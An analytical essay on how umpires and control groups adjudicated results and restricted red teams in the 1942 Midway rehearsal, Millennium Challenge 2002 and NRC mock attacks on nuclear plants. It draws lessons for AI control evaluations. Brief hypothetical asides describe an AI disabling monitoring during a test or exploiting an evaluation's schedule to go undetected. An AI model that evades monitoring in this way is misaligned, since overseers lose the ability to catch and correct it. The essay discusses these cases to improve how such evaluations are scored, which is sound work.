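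During the game, land-based American aircraft bombed the Japanese carriers while most of the carriers' own planes were away attacking Midway. Okumiya threw dice, as the rules required, and ruled that the Americans had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk but *Akagi* only slightly damaged. *Kaga* was later returned to play for the next part of the game, an invasion of Fiji and New Caledonia. (American staff restored sunken ships in much the same way in Millennium Challenge 2002.) Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle a month later.

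Ugaki had a fair case for reducing the hits. The American rules of 1937 offer a rough comparison. They gave a bomb from a level bomber at 9,000 feet an 8% chance of hitting a large ship, or 2.4% if the ship was making more than 25 knots. At 2.4%, nine hits would take about 375 bombs. Dive bombers had an 8% chance against the same fast ship and would still have needed more than 110 bombs. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly and hit none of them, so Ugaki's three hits were closer to the truth than the nine that the dice gave. Peter Perla, an American wargame analyst, defends the ruling on much the same ground in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990).

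In the actual battle, the hits came from American carrier aircraft. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's post-war study, counted three bombs on *Soryu*, two on *Akagi* and four on *Kaga* in a single dive-bombing attack. The total is also nine, but this is a coincidence and doesn't vindicate Okumiya's dice roll, which was for a different attack by different aircraft.

*Kaga*'s return is harder to judge. If the staff wanted to practise invading Fiji, they needed carriers, and it was reasonable to refloat one. McHugh's director could do the same to improve a game. The danger was that the planners would then forget that, even by Ugaki's own figures, Japan had lost a large carrier in the game's Midway operation.

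The dice story may not be reliable. Remembered Sky's *1942*, a blog history of the carrier war, traces persistent myths about Midway to historians' reliance on Fuchida's book. For example, Fuchida claimed that the Japanese carriers were within five minutes of launching a counterattack when the bombs fell. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully rejected this claim in *Shattered Sword* (2005) after studying Japanese flight records. That does not refute the dice story, which Okumiya told as an eyewitness, but he was also the umpire whom Ugaki had overruled, and he was writing after a defeat for which many people wanted to blame the planners.

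Popular versions have also changed what happened. In one from the Navy League, an American association that supports the sea services, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled his moves "impossible". That would be a limit on moves, whereas Fuchida and Okumiya describe a change to an outcome. In their book, the threat from American carriers came up when someone asked what the carrier force would do if they appeared on its flank during the attack on Midway. The force's staff officer gave a vague answer, and Ugaki told them to give the matter more thought. If this is right, Ugaki gave the most useful warning of the rehearsal, even though he also overruled the dice.

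Friedman also questions the exercise as a whole. At Newport each side tried to wreck the other's plan, whereas the Japanese, as he describes it, played through their own operation on the table and then asked whether anything could go wrong. The red side had so little freedom that even an honest umpire could not have made up for it.

### A missing weapon and a cancelled result

The people in the room could see that Ugaki had reduced the number of hits. Okumiya knew what he had rolled, and a clerk could have written down both numbers, nine and three, with the reason for the change, so that the planners could consider each. At Newport, nobody knew the Type 93 torpedo's true range, so nobody could have recorded it next to the false one. Replaying the game would not have exposed the mistake either, because every umpire would have used the same figure.

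Overruling does most harm when the person doing it has a stake in the plan, as Ugaki did. But banning it altogether would remove one of the few ways to deal with a gap in the rules. A Newport director who suspected that Japanese torpedoes were better than the tables allowed could have given them a longer range in one game and compared the losses. He would have needed permission to depart from the rule book and some reason to suspect that the tables were wrong.

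Ugaki could have used his judgement without cancelling any results if he had followed Meckel's procedure. Before Okumiya threw the dice, Ugaki could have said that land-based bombers rarely hit fast ships, lowered the odds of a hit and promised to accept the result. If *Kaga* had still been sunk, the staff could have returned the carrier to the game for the Fiji operation while keeping it on the list of ships lost at Midway.

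## Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week exercise in which the US Joint Forces Command tested its ideas for fighting future wars. It cost $250 million, more than any earlier American military simulation. It is famous because the red team sank much of the American fleet near the start and the control group put the ships back. The staff at the Midway rehearsal had also put *Kaga* back after it was sunk, but the records from 2002 are much better. They include a naval expert's ruling and the control group's separate ruling on the same attack.

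### The concepts and the promise

The command set the scenario in 2007 and wanted to know whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations" by then. Myers (2002), one of the command's own analysts, states the hypothesis in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. An improved joint headquarters would draw on an "operational net assessment", a shared study of the enemy as a political, economic and military system. It would then use "effects-based operations", which aim more at the enemy's will and ability to act than at destroying enemy forces. With these advantages, the force of 2007 should be able to win quickly against a determined enemy.

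Congress had told the command to use both live troops and simulation. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations across the United States. The command linked 42 computer models to track the war as a whole, while real paratroopers and marines practised the landings on training grounds. In the scenario, a rogue general controlled the south of a fictional country on the Gulf and had seized disputed islands. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350, and Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, led a red team of 90 and played the rogue general.

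Van Riper had also played the enemy in the command's 2001 experiment, Unified Vision, where he led a landlocked country with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that at a crucial point the control group told him the Americans had destroyed all 21, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The staff had assumed that future sensors would have found them. The command then told Congress that the experiment had supported effects-based operations. But such operations depend on knowledge of the enemy, which the staff had assumed the Americans would have, so the ruling could not be evidence for them.

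Van Riper complained, and the command promised him that the next year's exercise would be honest and allow free play. General William Kernan, who headed the command, publicly repeated the promise just before Millennium Challenge began and said the opposing force could win.

The red commander, Van Riper, left the most detailed record of how the staff kept the promise. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) lists the limits on his side and rates how much each one harmed the test of the command's concepts. He dated the report 12 August, a few days before the quarrel reached the newspapers. It stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request that a National Security Archive researcher had made eleven years earlier (National Security Archive, 2024).

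Van Riper called his ratings subjective, and he was hardly neutral. Zenko writes that Van Riper thought the new concepts dangerous and set out to expose their weaknesses. But he rated several of his own complaints as minor, including one about a simulated news network that favoured Blue, and quoted the control group's messages with their dates and times.

### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper thought Blue had left the rogue general no reason to wait. A declaration on 25 July gave him two days to meet eight demands, the last of which, according to Zenko, was surrender. Blue had ignored two attempts to open talks. The American government had announced a policy of pre-emption that summer, so he expected an attack whatever he did. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use rehearsed over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of American amphibious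 ships came through the straits, and he decided to strike first.

Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defences, and Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in five or ten minutes. He had hidden his preparations by sending the most sensitive orders by courier and having airfield towers signal to pilots with flashing lights.

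The missiles did most of the damage, and they were the kind of weapon that a regional power could be expected to own. Van Riper's report lists small boats, the fishing fleet and mini-submarines among the assets that "had minimal effects", although people often retell this as a victory of low technology over high. The timing and the silence were the less obvious parts of the plan.

Blue had some warning. According to an intelligence summary of 15 July, part of the operational net assessment, Red aircraft seemed to be training for a simultaneous missile strike on a valuable American ship. At a press briefing on 17 September, Major General Dean Cash, who led the command's concept development, recalled that the experimenters could see the attack coming and wondered why Bell's staff could not (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Bell himself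 had sensed it. The staff's failure to see the attack coming despite the warning was a useful finding about the concept, regardless of how many ships Blue lost.

### Three counts of the losses

The models recorded which ships the missiles hit, and a retired navy officer then assessed the damage. He had served for 30 years in surface warfare and had commanded a unit that teaches crews to fight fires and control damage. The ships he judged lost included major warships and four amphibious ships.

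Published accounts differ on how many ships were sunk. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, and other accounts give 16. One reason may be that the damage table in Van Riper's report lists ships "destroyed" separately from ships "out of action", so a cruiser that still floats but can't fight could go in either total.

The officer made his second count after a fault was discovered in the linked models. The fault had prevented some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles that Red launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which was generous to Blue because real defences would probably have let some through. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

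The control group ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Its column in the damage table lists ships as fully operational that the other columns list as destroyed or out of action. Van Riper writes that the staff had worked backwards to the figure from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF, or joint task force, was Bell's command). He adds that the models' results and the control group's rulings continued to differ throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

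The officer and the control group both used judgement to change the models' results. The officer estimated what the missiles would have done if the defences had worked. If Van Riper is right about the control group's reasoning, it instead considered how many ships Blue needed, which is a sensible question for someone running an exercise but does not produce an estimate of damage.

Restoring ships is also different from ruling that they never sank. In Zenko's account, Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the fleet, which implies that it had sunk. When a reporter said at the September briefing that the blue fleet had been sunk, Kernan, the head of the command, answered, "True, it was." But the control group's official ruling recorded four minor losses, so an analyst who worked only from that ruling would not have known that a carrier had been lost.

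Gary Anderson, a member of the red team, and Dave Dilegge, who also supported the exercise, write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the control group brought the fleet back several times, taking away some of Red's capabilities each time, until Blue could hold its own. The control group promised Red that the analysis would record the earlier results, but they write that this did not happen.

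In a control evaluation, an AI might disable the monitoring on the first morning of a two-week test. The staff could sensibly switch the monitoring back on, because otherwise they would learn nothing from the rest of the test. They would still have to record the first morning as a win for the red team, and the later runs would only show how the safeguards perform when that attack is no longer available.

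### Attacks that Red could not make

The dispute over the ships concerns the result of an attack that Red carried out. Van Riper's report gives more space to attacks that the control group forbade, delayed or scripted. The table shows his ratings of the effect on the command's ability to assess its concepts.

| Limit on Red | Reason the staff gave | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue | Too few people to run Blue's forces around the clock | Significant |
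| No attacks on forces travelling to the Gulf before the exercise began | Blue could not revise its orders during the gap | Moderate |
| No shooting down of two transport and tanker aircraft on 27 and 28 July | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the rogue general; later, secrecy | Significant |
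| Scripted play after 29 July | The models had to match the live landings | Very significant |

**Night attacks.** The ban on night attacks covered half of every day, and the control group revised it twice. Under the rules of 28 July, Red's ships could not move at night. According to a message at 3:40 the next morning, both sides could reposition, and Blue might start combat on land but Red would not. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, which doesn't match this message. Van Riper thought the changes did little harm, although they confused people and distracted his staff for two days. He objected to the ban itself, because it spared Blue from having to defend itself around the clock.

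**Attacks before the war.** Seventeen days of simulated time passed between the last planning event and the start of play. During those days, Red wanted to lay mines and fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The control group refused, so a carrier group and an amphibious group were already safely inside the Gulf on the first day.

This limit may have helped Red. It ruled out a series of attacks that might have kept the fleet away, but it also let the fleet come close enough for Van Riper to hit it. If he had mined the approaches, Blue would have had a good reason to stay farther out. A limit on one attack can therefore make another look more dangerous than it would be if the red team used both.

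On 29 July Van Riper said that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director replied that this did not fit the rogue general's persona. Van Riper thought that the persona clearly allowed it. When the red staff asked again on 1 August, the control group said instead that the exercise was classified only as secret and that Blue's response would have required a higher classification. Two days later the control group told Red that Blue's senior mentor, a retired officer who advised Blue, was taking control of where Red's chemical weapons were.

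Giving someone on the other side control over the location of Red's weapons looks hard to defend on any ground, because it took away a choice that had nothing to do with whether Red fired them. The earlier refusals had left Red with weapons it could at least threaten to use, and Van Riper used them as bait to draw Blue into bad positions.

From 29 July the exercise director scripted some of Red's play by sending instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. The live landings were approaching, and Blue had not yet cleared the way for them in the simulation. One message that afternoon ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them over the next thirteen hours. The exercise staff would turn off any surviving radars in the models during the two hours after that. Another message referred to "aligning numbers on the objectives" to produce the right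 balance of forces. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down as commander.

The scripting went well beyond the landings. On 5 August Blue's planners found they had too few troops to take four defended islands, so the control group had Red surrender two of them. Blue also could not find the rogue general it was hunting in the models. The staff scripted his location each day until a raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

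Van Riper offers three possible reasons for the surrender of the islands. The designers might have made Red too strong at the start, Blue's new methods might have failed, or the models might have left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second would count against the concepts. Once the control group had scripted the surrender, nobody could tell which reason was correct.

He also objected to smaller restrictions, such as fixed daily windows for launching ballistic missiles, which he rated as significant. Red's terrorists carried out nine successful attacks in Blue's area of operations, but Van Riper saw only one response. He blamed the control group for not adjudicating the effects of most of the attacks. In such a case, someone reading the score sheet may conclude that Red's idea was weak, when nobody had worked out its effects.

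### Results written for Blue

The control group's discretion could also create successes. Early in the exercise, Blue planned a special-operations raid on a terrorist group, and Bell later praised it as proof that the operational net assessment could let a small force replace a large one. Van Riper writes that a cell in the control group, rather than the assessment, had given Blue's staff the intelligence for the raid, and that people later altered the assessment's database to make the raid appear to follow from it.

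At the September briefing, Cash described what sounds like the same episode. He said Bell had struggled to choose between a conventional attack and a strike on a few individuals until the net assessment convinced him. If this was the same raid, the command's best anecdote in support of the concept depended on help from the control group.

The staff also removed consequences of Blue's mistakes. On 5 August Blue bombed a store of chemical warheads to avoid more casualties among its own troops. The control group ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and that nobody had died. But Kernan and Cash, discussing what appears to be the same strike, said that it would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, and Cash thought that the staff should never have allowed it. So the experimenters learned from the mistake even though the official ruling left out its consequences.

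### The command's defence

Kernan argued mainly that the exercise was short of time. The command had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and some of the ships only briefly, because American forces were also fighting in Afghanistan. In a real war, a commander who found nerve agent on his landing ground would wait for it to clear or land somewhere else, but the exercise schedule allowed neither.

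This is a better argument than Van Riper's report acknowledges. An enemy who contaminated the landing ground during those 36 hours would be exploiting the timetable of the exercise, which no real enemy could do. Allowing the attack while keeping the dates would have made chemical weapons look too effective, but banning them made Blue's task look too easy. In a control evaluation, an AI might similarly succeed only because the staff have to finish on Friday and can't pause to investigate an alarm. The designers should neither count that as an ordinary win nor conclude that the attack is harmless.

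The live timetable is only part of the explanation, because the simulated war did not have to follow the live landings. The troops could have practised their jumps at the agreed hour while the models showed a Blue force still waiting offshore. Kernan agreed in effect that combining the two had been a problem. He preferred simulation alone for this sort of test, because the staff can stop it, reset it and rerun it as often as they need.

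He also argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. The command was studying how commanders and staffs planned, shared information and made decisions, and sometimes it had to force events to see this. In one case the staff pushed Bell into a hurried, risky raid because they cared more about how fast he could plan it than whether he won. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a military news report from before the event, shows that Kernan was already stressing that it was an experiment and that he expected some things to fail.

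The distinction works for some of the command's questions. You can learn whether a general can talk to his staff from an aircraft without knowing who would win the battle. But the central hypothesis was that the new force could beat a determined enemy quickly, and the control group could not test that while deciding when the enemy would lose.

Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But Zenko quotes the command's 752-page final report as saying that the staff had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report also acknowledges that changes to the rules of engagement may have given Blue an advantage. Yet its opening summary, which the Hoover Institution has published, calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far.

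The denial and the admission may both be accurate, but for different dates. Van Riper claims only that the result was settled "from at least 31 July", a week after play began. The messages he quotes seem to come from people trying to save the schedule, and one writer complains of being "up against a real world event". Trying to save the schedule is less sinister than planning to rig the game, but it had much the same effect on the evidence.

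Anderson and Dilegge point out that the people who owned the concepts also ran the red, blue and control teams and analysed the results. Cash's office had both developed the concepts and designed the experiment, though he insisted that he worked hard to make the concepts fail. Soon after the scripted victory, senior officers claimed that the exercise had validated every major concept. But at the September briefing Kernan presented only two of the four main concepts as ready, and said that effects-based operations needed more work. Myers concluded that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale that the command wanted.

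The findings that held up best in an outside review were mostly those that did not depend on who had won. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) considered the results of the exercise, but not its design or conduct. The task force was impressed by the new headquarters, the tools for sharing information and the linking of so many simulations. It was not convinced that the exercise had taught the command much about effects-based operations, and it could not tell how far Red had been able to oppose the fleet's arrival. It also complained that the command's presentations mixed what had happened with what people thought about it.

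### Rules, judgement and the sunken fleet

Teachers of wargaming have long used Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a game. The fixed rules in the models let Red's surprise attack succeed, and the control group then used its discretion to cancel the result. The usual moral, that a clever red team needs free play and that rules get in its way, therefore gets adjudication nearly backwards, though it is largely right as a complaint about the limits on Red's moves.

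This does not show that models are better judges than people, because the models were wrong about several things, and some of the errors favoured Red. The live amphibious ships had to keep to training lanes close to the shore, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to match. According to Kernan, the fleet would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' self-defence systems because, in the naval model, which was built for war on the open sea, they kept firing at passing airliners and merchant ships.

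The retired officer's correction may have covered part of the self-defence problem, but it did not cover the ships' position, which is the strongest reason to doubt his count. This doesn't justify the figure of four, because the control group did not reach it by moving the ships back over the horizon and recalculating the damage. Blue might have lost far fewer ships from there, but Van Riper might also have chosen different weapons or waited for a better moment, so nobody can work out the losses by subtracting a few hits from the original attack.

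A reporter at the briefing suggested that the ships' position might have been a fair test, because the navy had said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters. Cash disagreed and pointed to the faults in the models, but he also asked why the staff had not foreseen the danger. Even if the ships were in the wrong place, Blue's screens showed them there, and Blue's planners could have tried to protect them.

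Other errors favoured Blue. The models let its ships fire 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than would have existed, even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of these defences. He trusted the modelled hits on the fleet more than the modelled hits on his own missiles. He had a specific reason for each view, but both views also suited him as leader of the red team.

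Better adjudication, by models or umpires, would not have helped assess the attacks that Red was not allowed to make. The staff could at least have kept a list of refused moves, with the reason for each, and asked an expert to estimate roughly what each move might have done. Van Riper compiled much of such a list himself, but he had a grievance, and the Pentagon kept the list secret for more than twenty years.

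The command could also have rerun the opening attack on the fleet in simulation, with the ships over the horizon and the defences on, and let Van Riper plan again. If Blue had still lost the carrier, the navy's objection would have been much weaker. If the ships had survived, the command would have learned how much their safety depended on staying away from the coast. Kernan described the advantages of such reruns at the briefing but did not mention having tried one. The repeated runs that Anderson and Dilegge describe were no substitute for this, because the control group had weakened Red before each of them.

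## Mock attacks on US nuclear power plants, 1991 to 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial nuclear power plants, has run what it calls force-on-force exercises since 1991. Mock terrorists try to reach a plant's safety equipment while its guards try to stop them. The attackers may use only what a written definition of the threat allows. The exercises are much smaller than Millennium Challenge, which happened only once. They are closer to a control evaluation than the earlier cases are, because they repeatedly test a defence against an adversary whose abilities are fixed in advance.

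### The attacker on paper

NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the written definition, called the design basis threat, as the set of characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics that plants must be able to defend against. It covers the number of attackers, their training and their weapons, so in the terms used here it limits the mock attackers' moves. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the threat is or how much of it an exercise used.

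The NRC issued the first version of the design basis threat in 1977, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1993, after the first attack on the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant. In April 2003 it issued a tougher version, which it called the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to meet under existing law. This combines a forecast of what terrorists might do with a judgement about how much defence the government can fairly demand from a company. An attack may therefore fall outside the definition because it is unlikely or because guards could not stop it.

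To win, the attackers must reach every item in a target set chosen by the NRC, so reaching two out of three is a loss. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Engineers make that judgement when they draw up the set, so nobody has to decide during the exercise whether the reactor would have melted down. They exclude any "extraordinary actions" by the plant's operators, so a last-minute rescue can't change the result.

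A mock adversary force plays the terrorists. Both sides carry weapons with laser transmitters and wear sensors, and an alarm registers each hit. This equipment, the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, adjudicates gunfire rigidly. Other simulations stand in for explosives. Controllers keep the exercise safe and make sure that both sides follow the rules.

### Extra guards and rubber guns

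From 1991 to 2001 the exercises were part of a programme called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. No law required the programme, and plants took part voluntarily, each about once every eight years. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). At 27 of the 57, or 47%, the guards failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has argued for tighter plant security for more than 20 years.

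GAO read the reports on all 80 evaluations carried out up to September 2001 and found several problems with them:

- Plants had up to 12 months' notice. In at least 45 evaluations they had given the guards extra training or added guards, barriers or defensive positions, all of which they could drop afterwards.
- The attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers. They had no training in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in seeing the plant win.
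- Both sides generally carried rubber guns. Plant employees acting as controllers decided who had been hit, and in one exercise they could not tell when anyone had fired.
- The NRC never tested several of the abilities in the design basis threat.

Because the guns were rubber, umpires had to use their own judgement to decide the effect of each shot, which is called free adjudication. The conditions for this were about the worst possible, because the umpires worked for one side and sometimes couldn't see the shots.

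The extra preparation seems to have made a large difference. Plants that had boosted their defences lost at least one exercise in 10 of 45 evaluations (22%), compared with 19 of 35 (54%) for plants that kept to their normal security plans. The real gap may be wider. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plans called for, by an average of 80%, although the reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 evaluations recorded as normal also had extra guards, and the loss rate for plants with their usual numbers was probably above 54%. But the plants chose whether to prepare, and the ones that did may have had better guards to begin with.

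GAO's two groups add up to 29 failures in 80 evaluations, or 36%, which is hard to reconcile with Lyman's 27 failures at the first 57 plants. Either the guards lost in only two of the last 23 evaluations, or the two counts use different definitions of failure.

The official in charge of the programme told GAO why the exercises left out part of the design basis threat: if the NRC had tested all of it, the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might have been abolished. The fear was reasonable. Lyman writes that the industry, embarrassed by the results, pushed the NRC into closing the programme in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises, filed a formal dissent, and the NRC reversed the closure after the dispute reached the press. A red team at an AI company would face the same pressure if the company could cancel an evaluation that went badly.

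### A trained attacking team

The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 2001 because they would have distracted guards who were already on the highest alert, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC ran pilot exercises in 2003 and began a redesigned programme in November 2004, with a stronger design basis threat and an inspection of each plant every three years. Congress made the three-year cycle a legal requirement in 2005.

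The pilots had shown that the mock attackers did not always fight like a credible, well-trained force. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes the argument over who should replace them. The industry wanted each plant to keep forming its own team, because its representatives feared that a single standing team would improve with practice until it exceeded the design basis threat.

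They had a point, because a team that attacks plants for a living will know more about them than most terrorists could. But part of what the team learns is where the defences are weak, which is what the inspections are meant to find out. The same question arises when a red team spends months attacking one set of AI safeguards. If the designers think a real adversary would know less, it would be better to limit the team's information than to replace the team with beginners.

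The commissioners chose a standing team from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, then gave the job to Wackenhut, a security company whose guards protected about half of the country's nuclear plants. The inspector general found that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to keep the attackers and guards apart, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation. The NRC could not enforce these voluntary steps. The Department of Energy had offered to supply its own team, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of the options they sent to the commissioners.

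The industry still manages the mock attackers. NEI runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. NRC inspectors and military special-operations advisers oversee both.

### A current inspection, step by step

The NRC staff set out the procedure in February 2026, two months before the commissioners approved changes to it.

1. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the plant, study its written defence strategy and play through attacks on a tabletop. They then write a scenario aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock adversary force turns it into a detailed mission narrative, which the inspectors approve and pass to the plant.
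2. **Two weeks in between** (three from 2027). The plant draws up planning tables for the events and the controllers, and works out any simulations the exercise needs. The attackers rehearse. During this time the plant may challenge any part of the scenario that it considers unrealistic, outside the design basis threat or too vague.
3. **Exercise week.** The attackers carry out the mission against a second guard force, while the normal force continues to protect the plant.
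4. **Assessment.** The inspectors evaluate the exercise and the plant's own critique of it, and label the result effective, ineffective or indeterminate.

The plant has to make its objections before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed. The same timing made Meckel's procedure fairer than Ugaki's. It is also fairly easy to settle whether an attack falls outside the design basis threat, because both sides can consult the document. Whether an attack is "unrealistic" is more a matter of opinion, and the plant has an interest in the answer. NEI has its own guideline for resolving these disputes and asked the NRC to review and endorse it in 2025, according to the NRC's *Response to the Nuclear Energy Institute's Request for a Fee Exemption*.

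Giving the plant time to object means that some of its staff know the plan of attack in advance. The exercise is a fair test only if those staff keep the plan from the guards. In 2006 the inspector general thought the inspectors' checks would probably reveal a leak.

### When an exercise has no result

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines the three labels. An exercise is effective if the guards protect the target set, and ineffective if the attackers, in simulation, destroy or disable everything in it. It is indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the results so badly that the inspectors can't determine the outcome.

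One example of an anomaly is a serious mistake by the controllers. The other is when the guards beat the attackers with methods that the plant's strategy and training didn't cover. The NRC doesn't count this as a win, presumably because it is testing the strategy, and guards on another shift might not think of the same methods. Similarly, an engineer in a control evaluation might catch the AI only because she happened to open the right log file while looking for something else. Counting that run as a success for the safeguards would overstate how well they work.

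After an ineffective result, the NRC reviews the plant's corrections and runs another exercise. It automatically rates the failure "Green", its lowest level of significance, even though the attackers caused a simulated disaster. After an indeterminate result, the inspectors may require a new exercise, observe one that the plant runs, or only review the corrections, depending on how much they could learn from the first attempt.

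The control group at Millennium Challenge could have used the label "indeterminate" and held a rerun, because the simulated fleet was in the wrong place and some of its defences were off. That would have been more honest than ruling that Blue had lost four minor ships.

Inspectors could also use the "indeterminate" label to discard a result they dislike, because deciding what counts as an anomaly takes judgement. The requirement for follow-up and the published count of indeterminate exercises, which was zero in 2025, make this less attractive.

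Until 2025 the NRC had a fourth label, "marginal", for exercises in which the attackers destroyed part but not all of the target set. The 2026 rules leave it out. Such exercises would now presumably count as effective, so the record could improve slightly with no change in the guards' performance.

### The regulator's own failure rates

Lyman writes that about 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. In 2025 the NRC recorded 30 effective exercises, one marginal and two ineffective, across 18 inspections. (One inspection was at a nuclear fuel facility, not a power plant.) Two failures are 6% of the exercises, or 11% of the inspections if they were at different sites. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with none in 2020 or 2024 and never more than two in a year. If the other years had about as many inspections as 2025, that is roughly 3% of exercises, or between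 5 and 6% of inspections. The NRC's count therefore fits the lower end of Lyman's range if one counts by site and averages over several years.

Failure rates by site also depend on how many times the attackers get to try. The NRC ran three exercises per inspection until 2014, then two, and since January 2026 it has run one. Suppose a plant's guards lose one exercise in ten, and that the exercises are independent. The chance that they lose at least once is:

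- 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three exercises
- 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with two
- 10% with one

The share of plants that fail could thus drop by almost two-thirds with no change in security. Comparisons across these periods should count exercises, not plants. Control evaluations have the same problem if one developer reports the share of attacks that succeeded and another reports whether any attack succeeded.

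The improvement since the 1990s is still probably real. Plants now face trained attackers and a stronger design basis threat, and they lose far less often than they did against off-duty guards with rubber guns. Even Lyman, who has little reason to praise the industry, says that their performance has improved significantly. But the results do not prove that plants would stop a real attack 95% of the time, because the exercises cover only attacks within the design basis threat and the guards know roughly when to expect one.

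### Who should write the scenario

In March 2025 NEI proposed that plants write the scenarios for NRC exercises, using features listed by the NRC and subject to its approval. In May President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In July NEI asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises.

NEI repeated that request in September but offered a fallback. The NRC would set the main parameters and keep final approval, the plant would write the details, and a scoring method would limit the complexity of the attack. NEI said this would create a "structured and repeatable framework for scenario development".

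The claim about repeatability is only partly convincing. A common score could stop one plant from facing a much more complicated attack than another. But two scenarios with the same score can differ greatly in difficulty if one targets the weakest part of the fence and the other the strongest. NRC staff warned in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the quality of plant-written scenarios could vary across the industry. When one group of inspectors writes all the scenarios, it at least applies the same standards to each plant.

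The industry's argument about realism is stronger. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that plants know their facilities better than the regulator does, and that their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. A plant's staff probably could plan a very dangerous attack on it, but they would then have to fix whatever the attack exposed, so they have a reason to plan a milder one.

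Lyman made this objection in the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He compared plant-run exercises to professional wrestling and called such an exercise a "stage-managed event". The industry had proposed much the same kind of exercise in the late 1990s, when Orrik described the proposal as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

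The Department of Energy, which guards government nuclear sites, uses a compromise. A team at each site writes a catalogue of scenarios, an on-site federal security official approves them, and outside assessors choose which one to run. The assessors benefit from local knowledge, and the site doesn't know which attack to prepare for. The site could still leave its worst weakness out of the catalogue, so the assessors would need the right to add their own scenarios.

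### The decision of April 2026

The NRC's staff had recommended a compromise in February. Plants could write their own scenarios, but the NRC would still choose the target sets, the attack routes and the parts of the design basis threat to include, and would approve the finished scenarios. The staff also wanted to return to two NRC-run exercises per inspection and to stop observing the exercises that plants run themselves. They argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack.

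NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April, records the Commission's decision. The commissioners approved the larger role for plants but refused the second exercise. They also decided that after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC should only observe a single exercise run by the plant. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered this option. The staff had proposed nearly the opposite.

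| | 1991–2001 | 2004–2025 | 2026–2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses or writes the scenario | NRC | NRC | NRC, or the plant with NRC approval | The plant, with the NRC choosing the target |
| Who attacks | Guards, managers, police | Trained industry team | Trained industry team | Not settled |
| How players score gunfire | Mostly rubber guns | NRC laser equipment | NRC laser equipment | Not settled |
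| NRC-run exercises per inspection | Several | Three, then two | One | None |

The entry about the target after 2028 is based on Groom's statement that the NRC will still choose the target. The commissioners asked for a detailed plan by June 2028.

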